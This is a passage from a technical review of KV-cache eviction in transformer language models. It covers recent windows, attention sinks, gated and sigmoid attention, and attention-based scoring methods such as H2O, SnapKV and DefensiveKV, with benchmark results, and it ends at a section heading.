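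Huang and colleagues also replaced the trained retaining heads with untrained ones, which amounts to deleting entries at random outside the window. Accuracy on R.PassKey fell from 100 percent to zero. The paper lists a score of 34.00 for R.Number, but its average of 4.92 over nine tasks is only possible if that score was 0.34. Random scores can also delete the first tokens of the prompt, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of losing the number. It does show that a window of recent text can't make up for poor choices about which earlier entries to keep.

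Knowing the question makes a large difference even when the window stays the same. A variant called Locret-Q also puts the question at the start of the prompt, so that it can influence every score. On RULER, a set of thirteen synthetic long-text tasks, Locret-Q averaged 75.54 with Llama-3.1-8B on 128K prompts, compared with 82.20 for the full cache. Plain Locret, which the researchers ran on only 20 items per task, averaged 34.33. Both versions used a window of 2,500 tokens and a budget of 6,000. The gap between them was widest on tasks that fill the prompt with similar records and ask for one of them. On one of these tasks, Locret-Q scored 98.80 and plain Locret scored 5.00.

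Bhaskar and colleagues obtained a similar result with PyramidKV, a relative of SnapKV that keeps more entries in the lower layers. It scores entries by the attention they receive from the last 64 tokens of the text. When applied at the end of each block, it needed more than 93 percent of the full cache's memory, summed over the whole run, to keep 90 percent of the full-cache score on recall tasks. The researchers then appended the final tokens of the prompt to every block while computing the scores, and discarded the extra entries afterwards. This reduced the memory needed to 64 percent on recall tasks, and from 62 percent to under 35 percent on questions about long documents. The method only works if the system has the question before it starts reading. Because the blocks were about 32,000 tokens long, few tokens came directly after a gap, so the result is evidence about how to score entries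 but gives little evidence about how long a recent window should be.

The problem also occurs in the model's own answers. *G-KV* (2025) divided the last 512 tokens of an answer into four stretches and recorded which earlier tokens received the most attention from each. The selections differed, and differed more when fewer tokens were kept. The final stretch's selection overlapped more with the earlier stretches' combined selections than with any single one. So a token that gets little attention from one stretch can matter again later, and a system that judges importance by the latest stretch alone may already have deleted it.

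Newer models have the same weakness. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* tested SnapKV on Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025, and compressed the cache before the question arrived. With three quarters of the entries removed, the model's average RULER score at 8K tokens fell from 93.86 to 35.13. The paper's own method, whose scores don't depend on the question, reached 90.14 in the same test.

### Tasks that survive without a window

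Other experiments by Huang and colleagues show that a missing window doesn't always cause a collapse. They varied n_s on QMSum, a set of meeting summaries, with a budget of 6,000. Scores stayed about the same for short windows and fell for long ones, which the researchers attribute to long windows leaving fewer places for other entries. A window that the model needs for finding a number can therefore take up space that would be better used for other entries when it writes a summary.

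QMSum is not a sensitive test, though. With Phi-3-mini, the full cache scores 16.05, Locret 14.86 and SirLLM 13.70, so moderate damage would hardly show. A collapse would be visible, since storing the cache at 2 bits per number lowers the score to 2.73. Its prompts are also shorter than those in ∞Bench, so there are fewer rounds of pruning in which errors could grow. The result shows that a gap just before a block doesn't always ruin the output, but not that the gap is harmless.

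Locret also played 2,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a budget of 1,024 entries and no recent window. Huang and colleagues left out the window to match SirLLM, which keeps no recent tokens in this test. Locret won 33.78 percent of rounds and lost 33.98 percent, while SirLLM won 32.28 percent and lost 36.57 percent. Wins, losses and ties add up to 100 percent, so either the model always named a legal move or the scoring left out the rounds in which it didn't. Either way, its output did not become useless over 2,000 rounds without a window.

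The game is weak evidence that the model remembered anything. Each of the three opponents favoured a different move, and a player who noticed this could win far more than a third of the rounds. Locret's model tied 50 percent of its rounds with the opponent who favoured rock, lost 50 percent to the one who favoured paper and won 52 percent against the one who favoured scissors. These figures fit a model that played rock about half the time against every opponent. Any fixed mix of moves wins a third of the rounds on average across three such opponents, and Locret's model won almost exactly that share. A model could do this well with only the rules of the game in its cache.

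The model may lose its immediate context at each boundary between blocks, and smaller blocks create more boundaries. On NQ, a question-answering set, Locret's scores stayed stable as the block size fell from 4,096 tokens to 256, which creates sixteen times as many boundaries. The number of boundaries seems to matter little when the window is in place. The researchers did not repeat this test without the window, so the task may explain the stability as much as the window does.

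### An agent's latest step

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StepKV*, tested the role of recent context in agents, which work in steps. Each step consists of a thought, an action such as a web search, and its result. While the agents answered questions that required facts from several sources, the researchers removed from the cache either the step just before the current one, the step before that, or everything except the last two completed steps. They always kept the prompt and the question.

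All three removals made the answers less accurate. Removing the immediately preceding step reduced accuracy the most, which supports protecting recent text. But keeping only the last two steps also lowered accuracy, so the agent still needed evidence from earlier in its search.

This may not be the same effect as in Locret. The latest step contains the newest search result, and the next decision often depends directly on it. Without that step, the agent loses information, whereas deleting the end of a paragraph of filler from an otherwise unpruned context could disturb the model just by leaving a gap. Removing an equally long but irrelevant recent step would show how much of the damage comes from the gap.

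Methods that score tokens individually often delete recent steps. Feng and colleagues traced H2O and TOVA, which deletes the tokens that receive the least attention from the latest queries. Under both, a step could lose a large share of its tokens only one or two steps later. With the full cache, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly correct answers to 26.4 percent of questions in HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. H2O lowered this to 12.0 percent when it kept half the history entries and to 1.5 percent when it kept a fifth.

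StepKV, the method the researchers propose, reached 23.2 and 18.1 percent. It has no fixed recent window and permanently protects no step, not even the latest. It gives every token a priority that combines the usual attention-based score with a score for the whole step, weighted four times as heavily. A step scores well if its search result is usable and adds something new, and poorly if its action repeats an earlier one. A step's score rises if later search results overlap with its own, so an old step can regain importance. Without the step score, accuracy with the Qwen model fell by 3.4 to 15.6 points across three question sets.

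Feng and colleagues attribute StepKV's results partly to pruning only after a step is complete, which keeps the current step intact while the model writes it. But they also report that every method followed the same pruning schedule. If so, the schedule can't explain StepKV's lead over the other methods.

### How much recent text newer models need

A recent window alone isn't enough for long reasoning. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* tested Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with a budget of 2,048 cache entries per head. The model succeeded in 12.1 percent of its attempts when the system kept the most recent entries, and in 59.2 percent when the system used learned scores and a recent window of 128 tokens. With the full cache, it succeeded in 65.4 percent. The paper also examined 25 records of an agent fixing software. In 17 of them, the agent later applied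 a total of 39 facts from the original description of the problem. The learned method still had the entries for all 39 facts in the cache when the agent needed them, while the system that kept only recent entries had deleted those for 37.

Some results suggest that the window can be much shorter, or almost disappear. *ECOKV* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text, such as Qwen2-VL-7B, on tasks such as answering questions about documents and charts. Shrinking the window of recent tokens, in some tests to a single token, could improve results substantially. With a budget of 64 to 256 entries, a long window leaves little room for anything else. In this design, however, the same recent tokens are also used to score the importance of older ones, so a shorter window changes both which tokens the system keeps and how it scores the rest. Images also have no simple order in which the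 last tokens matter most.

The closest thing to a repeat of Locret's test on a newer model points the other way. In *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction*, the researchers trained scoring networks for Qwen3-0.6B, with 2,048 entries per head for RULER prompts of 8K tokens. They varied which tokens the system always keeps:

| Tokens always kept | RULER average |
|---|---|
| None | 4.72 |
| First 4 | 0.57 |
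| Last 128 | 57.81 |
| First 4 and last 128 | 67.60 |
| Full cache, for comparison | 70.01 |

A window makes as big a difference here as in Locret's test, but it takes up only 6 percent of the budget. It also plays a different role, because each token here attends to its own selection of earlier entries. Without a window, a token may not have access to the token just before it. In Locret, only the start of a block has this problem.

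The test is flawed because the protected tokens also affect how the scoring network learns. Training adjusts the network so that the pruned model's predictions match those of the full cache. If the system protects no tokens, a network that gives every entry the same score reproduces the full cache exactly during training, and so learns nothing about which entries to delete. This can explain the 4.72 for the version with no protected tokens. It explains the 0.57 less well, since protecting the first four tokens should already rule out that shortcut. Even so, each version used a network trained under its own conditions, so the results don't show the effect of removing the window from a finished, working system, as Huang and colleagues did.

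Garcia tested seven existing pruning methods without retraining anything and found that all of them collapsed unless the system protected both the beginning and the end of the cache.

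## Explanation two: the model loses its first tokens

Garcia's result means that a recent window doesn't always prevent collapse, because the start of the text needs protection too. The evidence for this goes back to September 2023, when Xiao, Tian and colleagues tried to make language models run indefinitely on a stream of text in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. The simplest way is to keep a fixed number of recent tokens and delete the oldest whenever a new one arrives. They found that this works only until the text outgrows the cache and the system deletes the first tokens, after which the predictions can break down.

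In one test, Llama-2-13B, a Meta model from the same year, had to predict a book of 65,000 tokens with a cache of 1,024 tokens:

| Entries in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Last 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| First 4 tokens and last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first tokens, and last 1,020 | 5.60 |

A perplexity of 5,158 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 5,000. With the first four tokens kept in the cache, that probability was above 1 in 6. The recent text was almost identical in both cases, so a lack of recent context can't explain the failure. The meaning of the first tokens can't explain it either, because four line breaks in their place worked nearly as well.

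Xiao and colleagues also recomputed the entries of the recent window from the raw text before every prediction. This gave normal perplexity, although it took up to 22 times as long per token, so the recent text contains enough information for good predictions. The damage occurs when the model uses stored entries without the first tokens that were in the cache when it computed them. When the window is recomputed, its oldest token can presumably take over the role of those first tokens.

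The failure also appears when models write their own answers. Xiao and colleagues joined many multiple-choice science questions into one stream and gave it to the chat version of Llama-2-70B. With a plain window, the model answered 0.12 percent of the easier questions correctly. Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens along with the window and renumbers the positions in the cache. With StreamingLLM, the model answered 91.37 percent correctly, compared with 91.29 percent when it received the questions one at a time.

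### Where surplus attention goes

Xiao and colleagues trace the failure to softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when none of the earlier tokens is relevant to the current query. In many models, most of the weight then goes to the first token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that this is harmless as long as the first token stays in the cache, because its value vector is close to zero and a large weight on it adds almost nothing to the output.

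The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. A token in the middle of the text can't serve every query, because the tokens before it can't attend to it. In Llama-2-7B, the 4,096th token of a text often gave more than half of its attention to the first token in every layer except the lowest two. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports sinks in many other transformers, including image models and older language models such as BERT.

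Deleting the sink therefore removes most of the softmax denominator, which increases the weights on the remaining tokens. Park and colleagues measured an average weight of 59 percent on the first token in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a token with that weight makes the other weights grow by a factor of 2.4. In a head that puts 99 percent of its weight on the first token, they grow by a factor of 100. If the sink's value vector is zero, that head's output keeps its direction but becomes 100 times too long. A head that should have contributed almost nothing then adds a large amount of irrelevant content to the hidden state, and this happens in many heads at once.

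*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves part of this account for a task in which a model must combine information from the context when a trigger token appears and output zero otherwise. Any softmax attention model that solves this task must form a sink, however it is trained, because its attention weights must sum to one and so can't all be zero. ReLU attention doesn't have this constraint and solves the same task without a sink. The theorem covers only this task, but ordinary text probably creates similar demands, since many heads are useful for only some tokens.

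Training also affects how strong the sink becomes. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) trained softmax models of about a million parameters on a retrieval task. Models trained to predict the next token at every position put an average of 31.6 percent of their attention on the first token. With the same architecture and data, the figure was 4.9 percent when only the final answer counted in training. This fits the theory, because a model that predicts at every position has many positions where a head has nothing useful to attend to. But the three runs with next-token training gave 45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 percent, so chance also matters in models this small. The models also barely learned the retrieval task under either objective.

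### Some models barely notice

If a sink were equally important in every model, losing it should do similar damage everywhere. Xiao and colleagues found large differences when they varied the number of first tokens in the cache and measured perplexity on 400,000 tokens from long books:

| Model | Cache size | No first tokens | First 1 | First 2 | First 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2,048 | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
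| Pythia-12B | 2,048 | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 2,048 | 460 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 3,360 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |

Falcon and Pythia got noticeably worse without their first tokens, but MPT and Llama-2 became useless. All four use softmax, so the sum-to-one rule alone can't explain why some were damaged more than others. The damage must also depend on how much each model relies on its sink and how well its later layers handle outputs of the wrong size.

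One token was enough to restore three of the models, but Llama-2-7B needed four. Xiao and colleagues believe the model learned to use several initial tokens as sinks because of how Meta prepared its training text. Meta put a start marker before each paragraph but then cut the text into chunks, so a training example usually began with an arbitrary token.

Some models tolerate a plain window on average. *Dynamical Kernel Attention* (2026) tested four attention designs on texts of 4,096 tokens with only the last 512 tokens in the cache. Perplexity stayed between 21.5 and 22.4, far from a collapse. But with rotary position encoding, which the Llama models also use, the loss on one token in a thousand rose by at least 5.38 compared with the full context. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave those tokens less than a two-hundredth of the probability it gave them with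 the full context.

### Training a model with a sink of its own

If models use the first tokens as a place for surplus attention, developers could provide a dedicated place instead. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training three models of 160 million parameters from scratch. The first was a standard model. The second had an extra learnable token at the start of every training example. In the third, they added 1 to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens could sum to less than one. They call this a zero sink because it is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are all zeros.

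| Model | No first tokens | First 1 | First 2 | First 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Learnable sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |
| Zero sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |

The model trained with a learnable sink token needed only that token and the recent window to reach its best perplexity. It also matched the standard model on ordinary benchmarks. This is the paper's strongest evidence for the sink account, because changing the training changed the role of the first tokens as predicted.

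The first column shows that without its sink token, the specially trained model had a perplexity of 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the standard model. Training had made the sink easier to protect but also made losing it far more damaging. A model trained with two sink tokens relied on both, and keeping just one gave a perplexity of 25.73. A dedicated sink therefore helps only if the pruning system always keeps it.

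The zero sink failed outright without the first tokens, even though pruning could not delete the extra 1 in its denominator. The model had evidently still learned to place attention on those tokens, so giving a model another way to satisfy the sum-to-one rule doesn't guarantee that it will use it.

### Fluent text without memory

A model can keep a stable perplexity without remembering what the system has deleted. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call StreamingLLM unsuitable for tasks such as summarizing long documents. They tested a version of Llama-2-7B on recalling facts at different distances. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, it answered 75.3 percent of questions correctly when the fact was 1,840 tokens back and none when it was 2,300 tokens back. A cache of 4,096 tokens raised accuracy at 2,300 tokens to 61.6 percent, but the model again answered none correctly at 4,600.

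The first tokens can also be worth keeping for their content. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, Llama-2-7B's chat version scored 11.6 with the first 4 and last 3,496 tokens in the cache, and 18.2 with the first 1,750 and last 1,750. Four tokens are enough to stabilize attention, but they can't hold the instructions and background that a prompt often begins with.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models*, report the same split between fluency and memory on streams of 128,000 tokens, although they don't name the model they used. Perplexity rose to 5.4 times its value on short texts with a plain window of 2,048 tokens, but by only 4 percent with four sink tokens. In both cases, recall of facts from two window lengths back was at chance, about 25 percent on questions with four possible answers. They argue that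 an ordinary token can't affect the output after it is deleted.

Entries still in the cache may contain traces of a deleted token, so that argument is too strong. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) tested this with a rolling window of 512 tokens and no protected first token. Five models had to identify a secret code from four candidates. Just after the code's entry became unavailable, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose correctly in 32 percent of trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 82 percent, Mistral-7B in 97 percent and Meta's Muse Glimmer in all of them. Eight tokens later, in a version with a longer introduction to the code, Llama was correct in 56 percent of trials, Mistral in 89 percent and Muse Glimmer in 96 percent. Mistral-7B and Muse Glimmer have windowed attention built in, which may have taught them to pass information forward from one entry to the next.

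At the last point where the code's own entry was still available, the window had already moved past the start of the prompt. All five models still chose the right code in every trial with the short introduction, and they averaged 92 percent with the longer one. These results are compatible with the collapse that Xiao and colleagues found. The code comes almost at the beginning of the sample prompts, so the models would have processed only a few tokens after the first deletion. The test also compares the scores of only four candidates, and a badly disturbed model could rank them correctly and yet be unable to write a sensible sentence.

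### Designs that remove the sink

Since 2025, several developers have tried to make the sink unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, place a gate after each attention head. The gate multiplies every number in the head's output by a factor between 0 and 1, computed from the hidden state of the current token:

o′ = o ⊙ σ(xW)

Here o is the head's output, x is the current hidden state, W is a learned matrix, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors element by element. If the head has nothing to contribute, the gate can shrink its output almost to zero, so the head no longer needs to attend to a token with an empty value.

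In a model of 15 billion parameters, the gate lowered the average attention on the first token from 46.7 percent to 4.8 percent and slightly improved perplexity. The sink disappeared only when each head could switch off its own output for a particular query. When all heads shared one set of gate factors, the first token still received 30.1 percent of the attention. When the researchers restricted the factors to between 0.5 and 1, so that the gate could never close, it received 45.1 percent. With a gate on the stored values, which can't respond to the current query, it received 29.7 percent.

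Rizwan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect in their tiny models. The gates lowered the first token's share only from 31.6 to 26.1 percent, well within the variation between runs. Their average factor was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the model of Qiu and colleagues, so they mostly stayed open. A short training run on a small model may not be enough to make the gates close. The design has nonetheless spread to large models. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers, and the other 69 keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache.

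Another approach moves the sink out of the cache. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS has a learned number for each head in the softmax denominator, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same design:

weight on token j = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(s) + Σₖ exp(aₖ))

The tokens' scores are a₁, a₂ and so on, and s is the learned number. If s is much larger than every score, every token gets a weight close to zero. Pruning can't delete s because it is part of the model, not a cache entry. With s fixed at 0, the formula is the zero sink that Xiao and colleagues tried. Learning s seems to work better, since Park and colleagues found that the first token receives only 3.0 percent of the attention in GPT-OSS-20B, which uses a learned s. According to the MiMo report, the learned number greatly improved models that combine windowed layers with full-attention layers.

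Some researchers replace softmax. Sigmoid attention gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so the remaining weights don't grow when an entry disappears, but pruning can still do harm. Li (2026), in *Sigmoid Attention as a Better Substrate for Learned KV Cache Eviction*, trained small softmax and sigmoid models and deleted random entries in every layer, always keeping the first four positions. Deleting a tenth of the entries changed the attention outputs by about 57 percent in both kinds of model. Deleting half changed them by 113 percent under softmax and 367 percent under sigmoid. Sigmoid models did better only when they had learned during training which entries to delete. One of these models lost 32 percent of its entries with almost no change in perplexity.

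### Whether sink-free models survive a plain window

The decisive test would compare two versions of the cache in a model without a sink, one with only a recent window and one that also keeps the first tokens. If the sink explanation is complete, the two should perform almost equally well. None of the studies of sink-free designs described here makes this comparison. Qiu and colleagues tested their gated models on longer contexts. After an extension to 128K tokens, these models scored 58.8 on RULER, compared with 31.7 for ungated ones. This shows that the gated models adapt well to length, but the cache was not pruned.

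The closest evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who ran StreamingLLM on models with strong and weak sinks. Their results show whether a sink-free model still works with little more than recent text, but not what happens without the first token, because every method they tested keeps it. The scores below are percentages of each model's full-cache score. RULER prompts had about 8,000 tokens, and the budgets for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were about one quarter and one half of the average text length.

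| Model | Attention on the first token | RULER, 2,048 tokens kept | MATH-500, quarter kept | MATH-500, half kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.8% | 42.4 | 71.3 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (gated) | 3.4% | 42.0 | 1.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (learned sink) | 3.0% | 39.3 | 73.9 | 87.1 |

On RULER, the strength of the sink made hardly any difference. The task requires facts from the whole prompt, and a window that holds a quarter of the prompt loses most of them in any model. On the mathematics problems, GPT-OSS did about as well as Qwen3, but the gated Qwen3.5 collapsed. Judging by its percentages, it solved one of the 100 problems at the smaller budget, compared with 89 with a full cache. The larger Qwen3.5-9B did almost as badly.

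The gate may not be the cause. Most layers of Qwen3.5, a hybrid model, carry a fixed-size summary, so pruning affects only some of its layers and may leave them inconsistent with the rest. GPT-OSS limits half of its layers to the last 128 tokens, so its developers had already trained it to work with little more than recent text in those layers. Park and colleagues also scored Qwen3.5 on a single attempt per problem and the other models by a different rule. They note that the 4B model's output formatting collapsed, which would greatly lower its score under a strict scoring rule.

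Results from the paper's own method, ValueDiff, suggest a more specific cause. Like StreamingLLM, ValueDiff keeps the first token and the last 128 tokens, but it fills the rest of the budget with the entries whose values differ most from the average, while StreamingLLM fills it with more recent text. With ValueDiff, Qwen3.5-4B kept 84.3 percent of its full-cache score at the smaller budget and all of it at the larger one. The collapse therefore depended on which older entries remained in the cache.

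## Explanation three: the wrong entries are chosen

A better choice of older entries kept Qwen3.5-4B from collapsing on mathematics problems. This suggests that models collapse because the importance scores rank the wrong entries highest, so the system deletes entries the model is about to need. If so, better scores should prevent the collapse without any change to the model.

### Keeping the tokens that collect the most attention

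Ranking cache entries by attention goes back to *H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, June 2023), which found that models distribute their attention very unevenly. In OPT, a family of Meta models, over 95 percent of the attention weights in almost every layer were smaller than a hundredth of the largest weight for the same query. The total attention that each token collected was also uneven, with a small set of tokens, which the paper calls heavy hitters, collecting far more than the rest. When the researchers hid these tokens from the model, its accuracy dropped sharply.

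H2O, short for Heavy-Hitter Oracle, gives half of each head's budget to the tokens with the highest total attention and the other half to the most recent tokens. Each new token enters the recent half and pushes out the oldest one there. H2O then compares that older token with the high-attention tokens and deletes whichever has the lowest total. It can only count attention from past queries, but in the researchers' tests this worked as well as a count that included later queries.

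To see what each half contributes, Zhang and colleagues tested them separately on OPT-30B with a budget of 20 percent of the prompt. The prompts contained five worked examples followed by a multiple-choice question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Task | Guessing | Full cache | Recent tokens only | High-attention tokens only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 43.2 | 25.2 | 26.6 | 43.0 |
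| PiQA | 50 | 78.5 | 55.8 | 67.3 | 78.5 |
| MathQA | 20 | 26.2 | 20.9 | 22.0 | 26.9 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 70.2 | 49.2 | 47.4 | 69.1 |

On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options each, the model scored close to chance when it kept either kind of token alone. Keeping both nearly matched the full cache. The recent-only version and the combination had the same budget, so the 17.8-point gap between them must come from which entries the system kept. When a smaller OPT model had to write freely with only recent tokens, it produced nothing but full stops and commas. With H2O, the same model wrote coherent sentences about a video game based on the story in its prompt, much as it did with a full cache.

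It is less clear what the high-attention tokens supply, but a further experiment suggests that it isn't mainly information. With a full cache, a model scored 44.8 on OpenBookQA with five examples in the prompt and 41.4 with none, so the examples added only 3.4 points. With a recent-only cache of 20 percent, it scored 28.4. By the paper's count, that cache holds about as much text as 1.2 examples, which is roughly the question. The cache therefore contained almost everything the model needed to score about 41, but the model still did much worse.

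The most likely reason is the attention sink. The recent-only version deletes the first tokens of the prompt, while H2O's score, which is based on total attention, keeps them because sinks collect the most attention. Zhang and colleagues noticed that many high-attention tokens stood at the beginning of sentences and took this as a sign that initial tokens matter. H2O thus probably protected the sink three months before Xiao and colleagues described it. A comparison with StreamingLLM, which also keeps the first tokens, is better evidence that choosing the right entries matters. The researchers gave a model ten documents, only one of which held the answer, and moved that document to different positions. StreamingLLM did badly whenever it had deleted the key document, and H2O did much better.

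### Why old tokens have an advantage

The H2O paper acknowledges that a score based on total attention favours old tokens, because more queries could attend to them. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens. Token 100 has received an average of 0.1 percent of the attention from each of the 900 queries after it, for a total of 0.9. Token 990 has received 2 percent from each of 10 queries, for a total of 0.2. The newer token gets twenty times as much attention per query, but the system would delete it first.

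Without space reserved for recent tokens, a new token would usually have the lowest attention total in the cache, and the system would delete it almost immediately. The cache would then hold mostly old text, which may be why the high-attention tokens failed on their own. Reserving half the cache for recent tokens gives each new token time to collect attention before the system compares its total with those of older tokens. That time is too short in chunked prefill, where H2O and SnapKV failed almost completely in Locret's hidden-number test.

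Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing each total by the number of queries that contributed to it, and got worse results. They don't explain why, but an average over a few queries is unreliable. A token that its immediate neighbours attended to strongly would get a high average, even though later tokens might not need it.

SnapKV avoids the problem by scoring entries with a fixed window of queries at the end of the prompt, so every entry has the same number of observations. It averages these and then smooths the averages over neighbouring tokens so that whole phrases are kept. CriticalKV, a later method, also multiplies the score by the length of the entry's value vector after projection to the layer's output, because a large attention weight on a very small value vector has little effect on that output.

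### When important entries stop being important

All these scores use past queries to predict which entries later queries will use. In *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (ICLR 2026), Feng, Guo and colleagues (2025) call this the stability assumption, that a fixed set of entries stays important for as long as the model writes. They argue that the assumption usually holds but occasionally fails badly, and that averaging gives a system no protection when it does.

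To test the assumption, they had Llama-3.1-8B summarize a government report. They measured an entry's importance to a query as its attention weight multiplied by the length of its value vector at the output, as CriticalKV does. They scored every entry using the last 32 queries, kept the top half, and recorded what share of the total importance that half held at each step of the answer.

| How the system combined the scores | Lowest share held by the kept half | Times the share fell below 0.5 |
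|---|---|---|
| One query only | 0.34 | 89 |
| Average over 32 queries | 0.33 | 65 |
| The paper's new rule | 0.61 | 0 |

With scores from a single query, the kept half held 92 percent of the importance on average, which explains why the assumption looks sound. But when the share falls below 0.5, the deleted half matters more, and the system would have done better to keep it instead. The worst moments fell between steps 150 and 320 of the summary. The model may have moved on to a part of the report that its earlier queries had ignored, though the researchers did not check this.

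Averaging made these drops less frequent, but the worst one was just as deep, because an average dilutes the few high weights that warn of a later drop. For example, if one entry gets a weight of 0.02 from all 32 queries, and another gets 0.001 from 31 of them and 0.30 from the last, their averages are 0.020 and 0.010, so the system prefers the first. But the second entry supplied nearly a third of a head's output for one query, and it will be missing when a similar query comes. The paper compares this to investors who maximize their expected return and ignore the risk of a rare, ruinous loss.

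### Scoring for the worst case

The remedy, DefensiveKV, replaces the average with a maximum and then raises the lowest scores to a floor. If Iⱼᵢ is the importance of entry i to query j, the old and new rules for a head with n entries and m recent queries are:

average: Sᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ Iⱼᵢ

maximum: Mᵢ = maxⱼ Iⱼᵢ

with floor: Rᵢ = max(Mᵢ, M̄), where M̄ is the average of Mᵢ over all n entries

The ideal score is the highest importance an entry will have during the answer. The system can't compute that in advance, so it uses the highest importance so far. It also applies a floor because 32 queries are a small sample, and an entry may look useless only because none of them gave it much attention. In the full method, the system applies both steps to the attention weights and then multiplies by the length of the value vector, so among entries at the floor, those with longer value vectors rank higher.

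The floor also affects how the heads of a layer share its budget. Each query's attention weights sum to 1. If we take each entry's highest weight across the 32 queries and add these up, the total is 1 when all the queries attend to the text in the same way and 32 when no two attend to the same entries. A head whose recent queries disagree therefore has a floor up to 32 times higher and tends to keep more entries. In these heads, past attention is the least reliable guide to later attention. On a retrieval test described below, the adaptive floor raised the score from 179 to 194, while the best fixed floor, the same for every head, raised it to 182.

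Feng, Guo and colleagues compressed each context before the model saw the question, so the scores couldn't depend on the question. With 20 percent of the cache, their method, DefensiveKV, lost an average of 4.8 percent of the full cache's quality over 18 datasets. Its variant Layer-DefensiveKV, which shares one budget across the layers, lost 2.6 percent. CriticalKV, the best earlier method, lost 11.1 percent. With 40 percent of the cache, DefensiveKV averaged 49.21 on LongBench with Llama-3.1-8B, against 49.20 for the full cache.

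DefensiveKV and CriticalKV use the same measure of importance and the same budget, and differ only in how they combine the scores of the 32 queries. Any difference between their results therefore comes from which entries they keep, and on hard retrieval tasks that difference was large. One RULER task with 32K tokens asks for one record among many similar ones. With 20 percent of the cache, CriticalKV answered 19.4 percent of the questions correctly and DefensiveKV answered 97.0 percent, close to the full cache's 99.4 percent.

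The gap was also wide when Feng, Guo and colleagues cut the cache to 10 percent and asked the models to find one or four hidden sentences in 32K tokens of text. They summed the scores from the two tests, so the maximum is apparently 200. With Mistral-7B, most earlier methods scored below 6, CriticalKV scored 28 and DefensiveKV 139. With Llama-3.1-8B, averaging gave 103, taking the maximum gave 179, and adding the floor gave 194. The rule also raised the LongBench average of an older method, Ada-KV, from 41.39 to 44.97.

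These results are the strongest support for the view that poor selection causes collapse, since changing one line of the scoring procedure turned near-total failure into near-perfect retrieval. But the tests used a favourable setting, in which the system prunes once, after the model has read the full context, and always keeps the last 32 tokens. The context's entries are therefore exact, and the model processes only the question and the answer with entries missing. These tests don't show whether the rule would prevent collapse in a model that has to read most of a long prompt with a pruned cache.

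### Can a pruned cache beat a full one?

Pruning may sometimes do better than the full cache, which this report has so far treated as the upper limit. Zhang and colleagues reported a few small gains, such as 26.87 against 26.23 on MathQA, and suggested that pruning has a regularizing effect. In *Make Each Token Count*, first released in May 2026, Bui, Nguyen and colleagues argue more generally that a full cache can be worse than a well-pruned one because irrelevant tokens draw attention away from useful ones, an effect they call attention dilution.

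Suppose a query has U useful tokens and D distractors, and that every distractor's score before softmax is at most Δ below the highest score of a useful token. The share of attention that goes to tokens other than the useful ones, δ, is then at least

δ ≥ r / (1 + r), where r = e^(−Δ) × D / U

With 10 useful tokens and a score gap of 3, 200 distractors take at least about half of the attention, and 2,000 take at least about 91 percent. Each distractor gets only a small weight, but their combined weight grows with their number. Pruning lowers the distractors' share if it removes a larger fraction of their weight than of the useful tokens' weight. If it keeps 90 percent of the useful tokens' weight and 5 percent of the distractors', the distractors' share falls from 91 to about 36 percent.

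The argument concerns shares of attention, and attention sinks show that a large share is not always harmful. The argument therefore works only if sinks count as useful tokens, as Bui and colleagues assume. Their trained system's behavior fits this assumption. On image problems, it deleted most of the image's content as the model reasoned, but many heads kept the two markers where the image begins and ends.

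Their method, DBTrimKV, adds a small network, called a retention gate, to each layer. For each new entry, the gate predicts a number β between 0 and 1 that says how slowly the entry will lose its usefulness. An entry that is a tokens old gets the score

β^(a+1) + β^(a+2)

which adds up its expected usefulness over the next two steps. After 1,000 steps, an entry with β = 0.999 still has a little over a third of its initial score, while one with β = 0.99 has practically nothing left. Age lowers an entry's score here, whereas in H2O it raises it. New tokens therefore start near the top of the ranking, and the system needs no separate recent window to protect them.

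The system ranks all entries from all heads and layers together and keeps those with the highest scores. Scores must therefore be comparable across heads, so all the gates share their final step. Without this shared step, accuracy on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, fell from 51.64 to 40.13 percent at an average budget of 256 entries per head.

### The gains and where they come from

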